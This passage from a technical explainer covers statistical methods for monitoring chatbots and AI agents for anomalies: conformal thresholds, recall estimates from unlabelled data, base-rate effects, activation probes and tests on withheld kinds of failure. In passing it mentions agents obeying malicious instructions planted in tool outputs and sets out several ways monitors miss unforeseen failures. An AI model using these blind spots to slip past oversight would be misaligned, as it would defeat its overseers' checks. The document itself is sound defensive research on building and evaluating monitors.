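The most powerful detector would rank inputs by q/p, the density of anomalies divided by the density of normal data, which nobody can calculate without examples of anomalies. But a developer who has a sample of normal data and an unlabelled sample that mixes normal data with anomalies can estimate the ratio of the unlabelled density to p. This doesn't require knowing p, q or π, the proportion of anomalies in the unlabelled data. As long as π is above zero, this ratio increases whenever q/p does, so it ranks inputs in the same order. At any given false positive rate, the best detector for telling unlabelled data from normal data is therefore also the best for telling anomalies from normal data.

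The earlier example with four inputs, in which a density detector performed at chance, shows what this achieves. The abnormal source in that example produced only a and c, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The figures below assume that 10% of unlabelled inputs are abnormal.

| Input | Normal probability | Unlabelled probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
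| c | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The ratio picks out a and c, as it would if the company had known the abnormal source. A single a looks ordinary, but the unlabelled sample contains more of them than normal data would. This is why Blanchard and colleagues recommend the approach when anomalies fall in regions that are also common in normal data. The approach is consistent with the theorems on the limits of learning from normal data alone, because the unlabelled sample also provides information about the anomalies.

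Rare anomalies make the method much harder to use. Blanchard and colleagues compare a detector with the best one that has the same false positive rate. They prove that the gap in recall equals the gap in the share of unlabelled inputs flagged, divided by the proportion of those inputs that are anomalous. If 4% of conversations are anomalous, flagging 0.1 percentage points fewer lowers recall by 2.5 points. If only 0.1% are, the same gap could lower recall by 100 points, so the guarantee is empty. They also bound the error from finite samples, for classifiers of finite VC dimension. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so if anomalies become ten times rarer, the developer needs about a hundred times as much data. When there are no anomalies at all, the classifier has nothing to learn, so they describe a hybrid that falls back on normal data alone.

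Shah tested WOODS, a 2022 method that applies much the same idea to neural networks. It trains the network to flag as much of the unlabelled data as possible, subject to limits on the false positive rate and on classification errors. Its AUROC for flowers was 0.762, compared with 0.826 for outlier exposure, and accuracy on the leaves fell from 93.4% to 91.6%. Shah also reports that training was unstable. But the unlabelled sample was an artificial mixture of about half leaves and half ImageNet-O images, and the test used cars, textures and flowers. The experiment therefore measured detection of anomalies other than those in the mixture, which are the ones the theoretical guarantee covers.

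### Calculating recall without labelled anomalies

Unlabelled data can also help a company whose monitor learned from something else, because they allow it to estimate recall without finding a single anomaly. A threshold flags some normal inputs and some anomalies, so

share of unlabelled data flagged = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × recall.

Blanchard and colleagues use this identity in their proof, written in terms of the inputs accepted. Rearranged, it gives

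recall = (share of unlabelled data flagged − (1 − π) × false positive rate) / π.

Suppose the monitor flags 1% of clean conversations and 3% of unlabelled ones. If 4% of the unlabelled conversations are anomalous, recall is (0.03 − 0.96 × 0.01)/0.04 = 51%. If 2.5% are anomalous, it is (0.03 − 0.975 × 0.01)/0.025 = 81%. Estimated recall falls as the assumed share of anomalies rises, so the company does not need to know π exactly. If it is confident that at most 4% of its conversations are anomalous, it can be equally confident that recall is at least 51%, apart from sampling error.

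That error can be large. With 10,000 clean and 10,000 unlabelled conversations, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a cautious company would claim a recall of at least 43% (with 95% confidence) instead of 51%. If anomalies are rarer, say one conversation in 10,000, and the false positive rate is 1%, estimating recall to within 10 points with the same confidence takes about 540 million conversations of each kind. At a million a day, collecting the unlabelled ones would take about a year and a half, and someone would also have to check that the clean ones contained no anomalies.

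The unlabelled data alone cannot supply the upper limit on π. If 4% of conversations are anomalous and half of those look exactly like normal conversations, the data will be the same as if only 2% were anomalous and all of those looked different. Blanchard and colleagues can estimate π consistently only by adding a condition on the anomalies that rules out this ambiguity. The company could instead have people read a random sample of conversations and count the failures, but the readers would have to be able to recognise them.

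The calculation also assumes that normal conversations have not changed since the company collected its clean sample. Suppose the company launches a new product, 2% of conversations are about it, and the monitor flags them all as unfamiliar. The share of conversations flagged rises from 1% to 0.98 × 1% + 2% = 2.98%, almost exactly as in the example above. With the same upper limit of 4%, the company would calculate a recall of about 50%, even if there were no anomalies. A recent clean sample reduces this risk, but keeping one up to date takes work.

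Even when all the assumptions hold, the estimated recall is an average over the anomalies in the sample. A recall of 51% could mean that the monitor catches about half of every kind, or that it catches all of one common jailbreak and almost nothing else. The estimate also applies only to the mixture of anomalies present when the company collected the data. If a new kind of failure begins next month, neither the estimate nor the guarantee for a detector trained on the unlabelled sample covers it. The company can collect a new sample and retrain, but the new failure must first occur often enough to show up in the data.

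## Setting the alarm threshold and controlling false alarms

The company has to choose an alarm threshold whatever examples its monitor learns from. It can limit false alarms using only ordinary conversations, and this works for any anomaly score. That limit is the only guarantee available to a developer who knows nothing about the anomalies. To guarantee a certain recall, the company would need to know something about the failures it wants to catch.

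### Conformal p-values

The company sets aside n ordinary conversations that the monitor did not learn from. These form the calibration set. For each new conversation, the company then calculates

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

Statisticians call this the conformal p-value. Suppose n = 999. If four calibration conversations score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000 = 0.005. The company raises an alarm when p is at or below 0.01, that is, when at most nine calibration conversations score at least as high as the new one.

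The limit on false alarms follows from a single assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 999 calibration conversations together with a new normal one would not change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the new conversation is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest score) to 1,000, and p is its rank divided by 1,000. It sets off an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/1,000 = 1%, and ties can only lower it.

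This argument doesn't depend on how normal conversations are distributed or how many features the monitor measures, so 999 conversations are enough, whereas the recall guarantees discussed earlier could require more samples than anyone could collect. The lowest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 99 calibration conversations the monitor would never raise an alarm. The calibration set must also contain only conversations the monitor wasn't trained on. Otherwise, the monitor would probably give them lower scores than other ordinary conversations, and more than 1% of normal traffic would set off alarms.

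### The false positive rate for one calibration set

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but the company draws only one and uses it for millions of conversations. If the 999 conversations in that set happen to have unusually low scores, later p-values will tend to be too low, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates.

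*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result to describe how much the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. With 999 calibration conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score. The share of normal conversations above it has the same distribution as the tenth-smallest of 999 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which is Beta(10, 990). The mean rate is 1%, but 95% of calibration sets give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%, or about 5,000 to 17,000 false alarms a day for the company. The rate exceeds 1% for almost half of calibration sets. With 99,999 calibration conversations, the 95% range would narrow to between 0.94% and 1.06%.

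A company that wants more assurance about its own calibration set can use a stricter threshold. If it flags only conversations that score above the fifth-highest calibration score, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(5, 995) distribution. The rate then averages 0.5% and is below 1% for about 97% of calibration sets, but the detector loses some recall.

This calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also provide a guarantee that covers every threshold at once, so the company could tighten or relax its limit later. They replace each p-value with a larger one so that, with a probability of at least 90% (or any other level the user picks), the false positive rate is within its limit at all thresholds simultaneously. With 1,000 calibration points, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.001 to 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. To get an adjusted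 p-value below 0.01, a conversation would have to outscore all but three of the calibration conversations. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that stronger guarantees can reduce statistical power.

### No guarantee of recall

A monitor that gives each conversation a random score meets the 1% limit on false alarms, but it also catches only 1% of failures of any kind. A monitor can meet the limit with even lower recall. The image models that gave house numbers higher likelihoods than their own training data would have flagged very few house numbers, but a conformal threshold would have controlled their false alarms just as well. For the same reason, a p-value of 0.005 means that about 0.5% of normal conversations would score at least as high, not that the conversation has a 0.5% chance of being normal.

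Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how much recall can vary under the same calibration method. They monitored a language model as it solved mathematical problems, using either a separate model that checked each step or the language model's own confidence in its words. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the separate checker caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitoring the model's own confidence caught about half.

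### When normal traffic changes

Exchangeability fails if normal conversations change after calibration, as in the new product example. If the new conversations score higher, the monitor raises more false alarms than the company planned for.

Conversation length is a real example. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, so it adds very little computation. They found that existing types of probe trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. One widely used type raised too many alarms on long inputs, and they had to design new types to fix this.

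If the company updates its chatbot, the scores can change even when the traffic stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes trained on one version of a language model after routine updates. Storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory mostly preserved the probes' performance, but fine-tuning the model on new examples often degraded it, especially for probes that look for private information. Duan recommends rechecking activation monitors after any fine-tuning.

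### Anomalies in the calibration set

The company may also have left some bad conversations in its calibration set. This usually causes missed anomalies rather than extra false alarms, because the bad conversations' high scores make the threshold higher than it should be. Suppose that five of the 999 calibration conversations are jailbreaks and have the five highest scores. A normal conversation then sets off an alarm only if at most four of the other 994 score at least as high, so the false positive rate is 5/995, or about 0.5%.

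Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that anomalies in the calibration set make false alarms rarer whenever they tend to score higher than the normal examples. They found this pattern in nine datasets. Low-scoring anomalies make false alarms more common, but the effect is small when there are few of them. With 100 low-scoring anomalies among the 999 calibration examples, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to 10/900 = 1.1%.

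Cleaning the calibration set by deleting the highest scores also deletes normal conversations. Removing the top ten from a set that was already clean would nearly double the company's false positive rate, to 1.9%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people read the highest-scoring examples and remove only the real anomalies. This needs few labels (they suggest a budget of around 50), but reviewers might miss a failure that nobody had imagined.

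### Alarms over many steps

Many language models now work as agents, which carry out a task in a long series of steps such as opening files and sending emails. A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it flags 1% of normal steps and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one alarm in a harmless task of 100 steps is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

The company would have to flag only about one step in 10,000 to keep the false positive rate for whole tasks at 1%. But steps in the same task are rarely independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without assuming independence, the rate for a task could be anywhere between the rate for one step and that rate times the number of steps. Here the range is 1% to 100%, so the company can infer almost nothing about the rate for tasks from the rate for steps.

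The company can fix this by calibrating on whole tasks. It gives each calibration task the highest score of any of its steps, then calculates p-values from these maximum scores. The 1% limit then applies to tasks, regardless of how the steps depend on one another, provided that old and new tasks are exchangeable. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate their monitors in essentially this way, raising an alarm if any step crosses the threshold. In tests on harmful conversations, false alarms stayed within the chosen limits. If tasks become longer after calibration, the guarantee no longer holds, because the monitor has more chances to raise an alarm during each task.

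Even a correct alarm may come too early or too late to be useful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a monitor credit only if its first alarm falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that completes the harm. When a malicious instruction arrives through a tool, such as an email the agent reads, this window is typically two messages long. Lowering the threshold can flag more harmful tasks but move the first alarm to before anything has gone wrong. All their monitors timed their alarms poorly when a user had split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, although some did well by the usual measures.

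### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Suppose that ten of the company's million daily conversations are harmful, and that its monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 45%. Feng and colleagues report that average recall for a guard model combined with two OOD detectors, on kinds of failure withheld from training. Each day the monitor will raise 0.01 × 999,990, or about 10,000, false alarms and 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 true ones, so only about one alarm in 2,200 will be true.

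In general, if a share π of conversations is harmful,

share of alarms that are true = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

Psychologists call neglecting π the base-rate fallacy. When harm is this rare, the false positive rate matters much more than recall:

| False positive rate | Recall | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 2,200 |
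| 1% | 100% | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 45% | 1,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 220 |
| 0.01% | 45% | 100 | 4.5 | 1 in 23 |

The last two rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold would normally lower recall as well.

Published figures often look much better because they assume that harm is common. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of misbehaving agents, reports that 60% of its best monitor's alarms are true. The monitor has a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6% on a test set where 8.1% of cases involve misbehaviour. If that rate were one in 100,000, as in the company's case, only about one alarm in 5,900 would be true. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also corrects for the base rate, which it assumes is 8%. It takes this figure from the rate of malicious requests by users and describes it as only a rough substitute for the rate of bad behaviour by models. Even at 8%, none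 of the models it tested caught at least 75% of the bad cases while keeping at least 70% of its alarms true.

Pramod and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate, a measure that does not depend on how common harm is. But their limit is 10%, at which the company would have 100,000 false alarms a day.

### Review capacity and the threshold

If reading a flagged conversation takes five minutes, 10,000 alarms a day would keep more than 100 people busy full time, and they would spend about 185 hours for each harmful conversation they found. That might be worthwhile if a single miss could be catastrophic. Most companies would start from the number of conversations their staff have time to read. If the company can read 200 a day, its false positive rate can be at most 0.02%.

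Whether a limit on false alarms is strict depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) considers a detector for industrial plants that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false positive rate of 1% would cause about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% about three. For language models, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calibrates each classifier in its comparison to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. That would still be 1,000 refusals a day for the company. OpenAI has operated at a much lower rate. According to the news report *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, a monitor of its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of tasks in about five months and sent around 1,000 to human reviewers, many of them deliberate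 tests. The workload can therefore be manageable, but these figures don't measure how much the monitor missed.

Stricter limits require larger calibration sets. For a limit of 0.02%, the company needs at least 4,999 clean conversations to be able to raise any alarm, and about 15,000 to be 95% confident that its own threshold meets the limit. It could instead try to control the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, does this on average with conformal p-values. But to flag five of a million conversations and keep the expected share of false alarms below half, the procedure needs p-values as low as 0.0000025, which require at least 400,000 calibration conversations.

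Another way to reduce the workload is to have a second monitor, one that uses more compute, check the alarms. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe accepts requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the higher one, and a language model decides the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. The team chose the thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with the greatest weight on false alarms about ordinary traffic.

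This arrangement can miss unforeseen failures in two ways. The language model never checks a request that the probe scores as clearly safe. It may also dismiss an alarm about a strange conversation because the conversation doesn't match any harm it can recognise, which would undo the benefit of the OOD detector.

### Thresholds for activation monitors

Gao tested whether activation monitors that rank examples well also work when the false alarm rate is limited. Gao set each threshold on separate calibration data so that the false alarm rate would stay within the limit with 95% confidence. The table shows results for monitors that combine activations with information from the text.

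| Task | AUROC | False alarms and recall, 5% limit | False alarms and recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes requests | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Predicting refusals | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Predicting that an agent will obey a malicious instruction in a tool's output | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20%, 58% |

The low recall in the first row is partly due to the small calibration set. With only 69 normal examples, Gao had to place the threshold for the 5% limit at the highest normal score, and the false positive rate ended up far below the limit. A larger calibration set would have allowed a lower threshold and probably a higher recall. A fourth experiment, on agents using a business website, had only 23 independent normal examples. Even a threshold at the highest normal score requires 59 for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold and did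 not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

The agent experiment had enough calibration data but failed for other reasons. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor. With the false positive limit set at 10%, the actual rate was 20% for the combined monitor and 18.7% for one that used activations alone. Gao calculates that a rate of at least 18.7% would have had only a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The monitor that ranked individual attempts best, with an AUROC of 0.922, caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt when the limit was 5%. These results show that a high AUROC is not enough to justify using an activation monitor, but they come from one small language model and one type of attack, so they do not show that such monitors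 generally fail.

A developer can also train a monitor for the range of thresholds it will use. Gao trained the refusal monitor to rank examples well only where the false positive rate was below 10%. At the 10% limit, recall rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, although AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. The result was exploratory, and a version designed for the 5% limit lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

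### Detecting a change in the stream

The company can also test whether its conversations as a whole have changed, using a family of methods called conformal test martingales. These methods compare each new conversation with all the earlier ones and calculate a conformal p-value, breaking ties at random. As long as the stream is exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the approach as gambling against this uniform distribution.

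Suppose the bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each new conversation multiplies it by 1.5 if p is at or below 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise. If the stream is exchangeable, the two outcomes are equally likely and the capital stays the same on average. By Ville's inequality, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) applies to this problem, the probability of the capital ever reaching C is then at most 1/C. If the company raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the test runs. A monitor that judges every step separately, by contrast, accumulates false alarms over time.

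If a change in traffic raises the scores so that 80% of p-values fall at or below 0.5, the capital will grow by about 20% per conversation and reach 100 after about 25. If the change instead makes some conversations score very high and others very low, so that half of the p-values are still below 0.5, this bet will lose money, although a bet on extreme p-values would win. *Conformal testing* (2021) designs its bets for one specific alternative and suggests spreading the capital over several, which slows detection. If the company divided its capital equally among 100 bets and only one suited the change, that bet would have to grow 10,000-fold to reach 100, which would take about 50 conversations instead of 25.

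Bets of this kind cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same, because they use only the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that using only the p-values makes it possible to construct bets that can accumulate evidence against exchangeability. These bets also cannot detect a failure that has occurred at a constant rate since the test began, because the stream is then exchangeable.

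Rare failures are nearly as hard to detect. If the ten harmful conversations a day were new, and 45% of them had p-values at or below 0.01, the share of p-values in that range would rise from 1% to 1.00044%. Even with the best possible bet on this range, the capital would typically take about 4.7 billion conversations, or nearly 13 years, to reach 100. A sequential test is much better suited to detecting a general shift in traffic, which means the company's threshold needs recalibrating. But if the shift includes a new kind of attack, a calibration set drawn from recent conversations will contain examples of it, and someone will have to find and remove them.

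## Testing on kinds of anomaly withheld from training

Limiting false alarms does not guarantee any recall, so the company also has to test what its monitor catches. To simulate unforeseen failures, it can build the monitor without its examples of some known kinds of failure, then check whether the monitor catches those kinds. Feng and colleagues' benchmark for chatbot monitors, MOOD, works this way, as does the harder of Ding and colleagues' two tests.

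### Withholding whole kinds

An ordinary test splits examples at random. If the company has 1,000 jailbreaks of ten kinds and sets aside 200 of them at random, nearly every kind will appear in both the training and the test data. Recall on the 200 then shows how well the monitor recognises kinds it has already seen. To test anything else, the company has to split the list of kinds instead of the list of examples:

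1. Sort the known anomalies into kinds.
2. Withhold some kinds completely. Choose the features, the method, the training data and every other setting without them.
3. Set the threshold on ordinary conversations, at a fixed false positive rate such as 1%.
4. Run the finished monitor on the withheld kinds and report its recall for each one separately.

The false positive rate has to be held constant because a monitor could catch many withheld kinds by flagging a third of all conversations. Separate recall figures for each kind matter because overall recall can hide a complete failure on one of them. If the monitor catches every example of six kinds, each with 1,000 examples, and misses all 60 examples of a seventh, its overall recall is still 99%.

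A company with examples of only a few kinds of anomaly can withhold each kind in turn and retrain the monitor each time. This uses the data well, but it tests the method of building monitors rather than the monitor the company deploys, which it will normally train on every kind it has.

### How much ordinary tests overstate

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested detectors on abnormal data that differed from the abnormal data used to build them. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets. A method first learns from normal images, for example by training a network to label them. It then uses abnormal images from a second dataset to fit whatever it still needs to distinguish normal from abnormal images, which may be a single threshold or all the weights of a network. Finally, the researchers measure its accuracy on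 new normal images and on images from a third dataset not used in the earlier steps, giving each group equal weight. They repeat this for every allowed combination of datasets and average the results.

The evaluation used seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs, and two types of random noise. Six of the collections served in turn as the normal data. Pairing a normal dataset with each of the eight possible abnormal ones gives eight pairs for the usual two-dataset test, but OD-test has 8 × 7 = 56 triplets. Excluding incompatible combinations left 46 pairs and 308 triplets on which to test each method.

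A network trained directly to distinguish the normal images from those in the second dataset was almost perfectly accurate on new images from the same two sources. When the abnormal images came from the third dataset instead, its average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. If it still classified nearly all the normal images correctly, it must have caught only about 36% of the abnormal ones.

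The methods that lost the most accuracy were generally those with the most freedom to fit the second dataset. No method was reliable on larger or more varied images, where average accuracy ranged from 60% to 78%. ODIN, which slightly alters each image and then applies a threshold to a rescaled softmax probability, did best on these images. The variety of the normal data seemed to matter as much as the size of the images. Most methods did much worse when the normal data were CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. The two datasets have the same number of images of the same size, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. A chatbot's ordinary conversations are even more varied than CIFAR-100.

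Part of the loss may come from the threshold. A score can rank the third dataset as more abnormal than the normal data, while a threshold fitted to the second dataset fails to separate the two. Setting the threshold on normal data avoids this problem, but does not help if the score ranks the new anomalies as normal.

Recall can fall much further than this. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) examined systems that monitor the network traffic of industrial plants for intruders. Researchers often report that such systems detect more than 99% of attacks and promote them as able to detect new ones, but they usually train and test them on the same types of attack. Kus and colleagues tested three published classifiers (a random forest, a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network) on a dataset of 274,628 packets from a gas pipeline's control system. About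 22% of the packets belonged to attacks, of 35 types in seven categories. The researchers left one category at a time out of training and repeated each test on five splits of the data, which took 35 training runs per classifier.

The random forest caught 97.8% of the packets that maliciously changed the system's parameters when every category was in the training data, but 2.2% when that category was withheld. (The paper's abstract gives 3.2% to 14.7% for the worst cases, but its results include this lower figure.) For malicious commands that changed a device's state, the recurrent network's recall fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when they were withheld. An operator would have had little warning from the usual figures, because recall for the other categories hardly changed and precision, the share of alarms that are true, fell by at most 1.6 percentage points.

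These classifiers learned from labelled attacks, so the results do not show that a detector trained only on normal traffic would fail in the same way. The results also come from a single pipeline. Kus and colleagues tried to add classifiers from four other publications but could not reproduce the results those publications reported.

More recently, tests on withheld kinds have revealed large differences between methods that performed similarly on known kinds. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a network to label healthy tissue and several common types of damage in microscope images of mouse liver. They withheld two kinds of abnormality, single dying cells and faults in the staining or processing of the slides. They compared seven scores for detecting unfamiliar tissue, setting every threshold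 without using the withheld kinds.

| | Best method | Other six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy pixels flagged | 0.35% | 0.28% to 0.57% |
| Known damage labelled healthy | 0.17% | 0.28% to 0.35% |
| Withheld kinds labelled healthy | 0.11% | 21% to 41% |

The first two rows alone give little reason to choose between the methods. The best method was a version of the Mahalanobis score with a separate threshold for each tissue type. It labelled about 11% of the withheld pixels as some known type of damage, which the researchers did not count as a miss because a pathologist would still look at the area. They acknowledge that two withheld kinds are too few to represent everything a laboratory might meet, and ask for more.

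### What counts as a different kind

The test depends on how the developer sorts the anomalies into kinds, and a detector may not distinguish the kinds that people do. When Kus and colleagues trained classifiers on the pipeline data without the attacks that inject malicious function codes, the random forest and the recurrent network still caught almost 100% of those attacks. This may not show that the two classifiers can generalise, because the withheld attacks use codes that never occur in normal operation, and so do some of the reconnaissance attacks, which remained in the training data.

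Kus and colleagues confirmed such connections in a second experiment, training each classifier on one category and testing it on the others. Training on either the function-code attacks or the reconnaissance attacks generally gave high recall on the other. Two categories that both involve false pressure readings showed a similar connection. Trained on one of them, the random forest caught 55.0% of the other, and adding the other five categories to the training data raised this only to 55.8%.

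The company could use the same experiment to sort its own examples. It would train the monitor on one kind of jailbreak at a time, note which other kinds the monitor then catches, and withhold connected kinds together. Sorting by label alone could mislead the company. Among attacks on parameters, leaving out one type often had little effect on recall, because another type that altered the same value remained in training. Recall collapsed only when the whole category was left out.

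Conversely, attacks with the same description can differ. Three types of attack in the pipeline data send random pressure readings. Two send values that are clearly out of range, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10^31, while the third mostly sends plausible ones, such as 7.52. All three classifiers had much lower recall for the plausible values when these were left out of training.

People's guesses about which anomalies are easy to detect can be wrong too. For the apple-leaf classifier, Shah expected photographs of cars to be the easiest of the three test sets, because they look nothing like plants. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.775 on textures but only 0.482 on cars, slightly worse than chance.

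In other cases, an anomaly is hard to detect because the measurements leave out what makes it unusual. Gupta, Muthukrishna and Lochner (2024), in *A Classifier-Based Approach to Multi-Class Anomaly Detection for Astronomical Transients*, trained a detector on simulated observations of 12 common types of object that change in brightness, mostly supernovae, and withheld five rare types. In a sample with realistic proportions (54 rare objects and 12,040 common ones), the 2,000 highest-scoring objects included about 41 of the rare ones, a recall of about 75% at a false positive rate of about 16%. One rare type, the calcium-rich transients, mostly got low scores. Astronomers recognise them by a calcium line in their spectra, but the simulated telescope measured brightness through only two colour filters, and in those measurements these transients look much like common supernovae.

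### Anomalies other than new classes

Most tests on images withhold objects of new classes, and a detector can do well on many of these without detecting other changes. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, introduced a benchmark called BROAD that covers five types of shift. Its normal data are photographs from ImageNet-1K, and its 12 abnormal datasets contain new classes, adversarial images, synthetic images from two generators, photographs corrupted by blur, noise, snow or brightness, and photographs that show objects from two known classes at once. The researchers tested detectors that need no abnormal examples. These are some of their AUROCs for a vision transformer:

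| Method | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corrupted | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ViM (features and logits combined) | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Combination of eight scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

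Averaging the Mahalanobis score over all layers gave the best result in the table for adversarial and corrupted images, but the averaged score ranked most photographs with two known objects as more normal than ordinary photographs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that detectors are reliable only for the kinds of unexpected input their designers anticipated. This is a little too strong, since most of the methods also detected corrupted images fairly well. But the results show that an AUROC of 0.97 on new classes is a poor predictor of performance on the other four types.

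The combined method fits a statistical model to the scores that several detectors give to normal images, and flags images with unusual combinations of scores. The researchers chose which scores to include without using abnormal data. The combined method averaged 0.84 over the five types, compared with 0.78 for the best single method. With an older network, ResNet-50, the gain was much smaller. The paper's text reports it as 4 percentage points, but one method in its table came within 2 points of the combined method.

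The photographs with two objects in BROAD came from a different collection, so a detector might have flagged them for some unrelated peculiarity of that collection. As a control, BROAD also includes similar photographs from the same collection with only one known class in each. All the existing detectors performed close to chance on these, so their results on the two-object photographs were due to the second object. The company needs a similar control if it generates its withheld failures with a script, because the monitor might catch them by their formatting. Testing the monitor on harmless conversations from the same script would reveal this.

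### Errors in the test data

Test results can also be too low, because many test images labelled abnormal are normal. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common anomaly test sets for ImageNet-1K and counted those that showed an object from one of its 1,000 classes.

| Test set | Images with a normal object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
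| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some of the errors come from the choice of classes. Places includes hayfields, for example, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. Others come from incidental objects, such as oranges in the background of a photograph of a flying fox.

These errors limit the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose it ranks every truly abnormal image above every normal one, and its threshold accepts 95% of normal images. On Places it would flag all of the 40.5% of images that are abnormal and about 5% of the rest, so its measured recall would be 0.405 + 0.05 × 0.595 = 43%. Its AUROC would be 0.405 + 0.595/2 = 0.70. A detector could beat these figures only by flagging images it should accept. Weaker networks can therefore look better than stronger ones. In the photograph of the flying fox, a vision transformer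 recognised the oranges, and the test counted this as a mistake. ResNet-50 labelled the picture a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which counted as detecting an anomaly.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set, NINCO, by checking every image themselves. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they recommend reporting results for each class because a single average would hide some failures. At a false positive rate of 5%, their best detector overall, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, had a recall of 2% for Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions. Its recall was 16% for doughnuts and 31% for spaghetti bolognese. A network trained on a larger set of classes labelled 92% of the fur seal images correctly, so the images do contain enough information to identify the animals.

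They also recommend testing detectors on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, including plain black, white and grey ones, and counting how many kinds a detector fails on, meaning it accepts more than 10% of the images. A camera that fails or gets covered could easily produce such pictures. Three of the methods that did well on natural images, including the Mahalanobis score, failed more than one of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With the ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while the maximum softmax probability accepted none.

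A company with a chatbot could create equivalent tests in an afternoon, using empty messages, one word repeated a thousand times, or random characters. Passing them would prove very little, but failing them would show a fault in the monitor that tests on realistic failures might never reveal.

### How withheld kinds leak into the design

Keeping a kind out of the training data does not keep it out of the developer's decisions. The most common problem is probably that developers try several methods or thresholds on the withheld kinds and report the best. Suppose the company withholds seven kinds and tries 100 versions of its monitor, each of which would catch half of all kinds in the long run. If each kind is an independent coin toss for each version, one version has a 1 in 128 chance of catching all seven. The chance that at least one of the 100 does is

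1 − (127/128)^100 = 54%.

Real versions resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but the best result would still overstate performance. To avoid this, the company can divide its kinds of anomaly into three groups: one for training, one for comparing versions, and one for the final test only.

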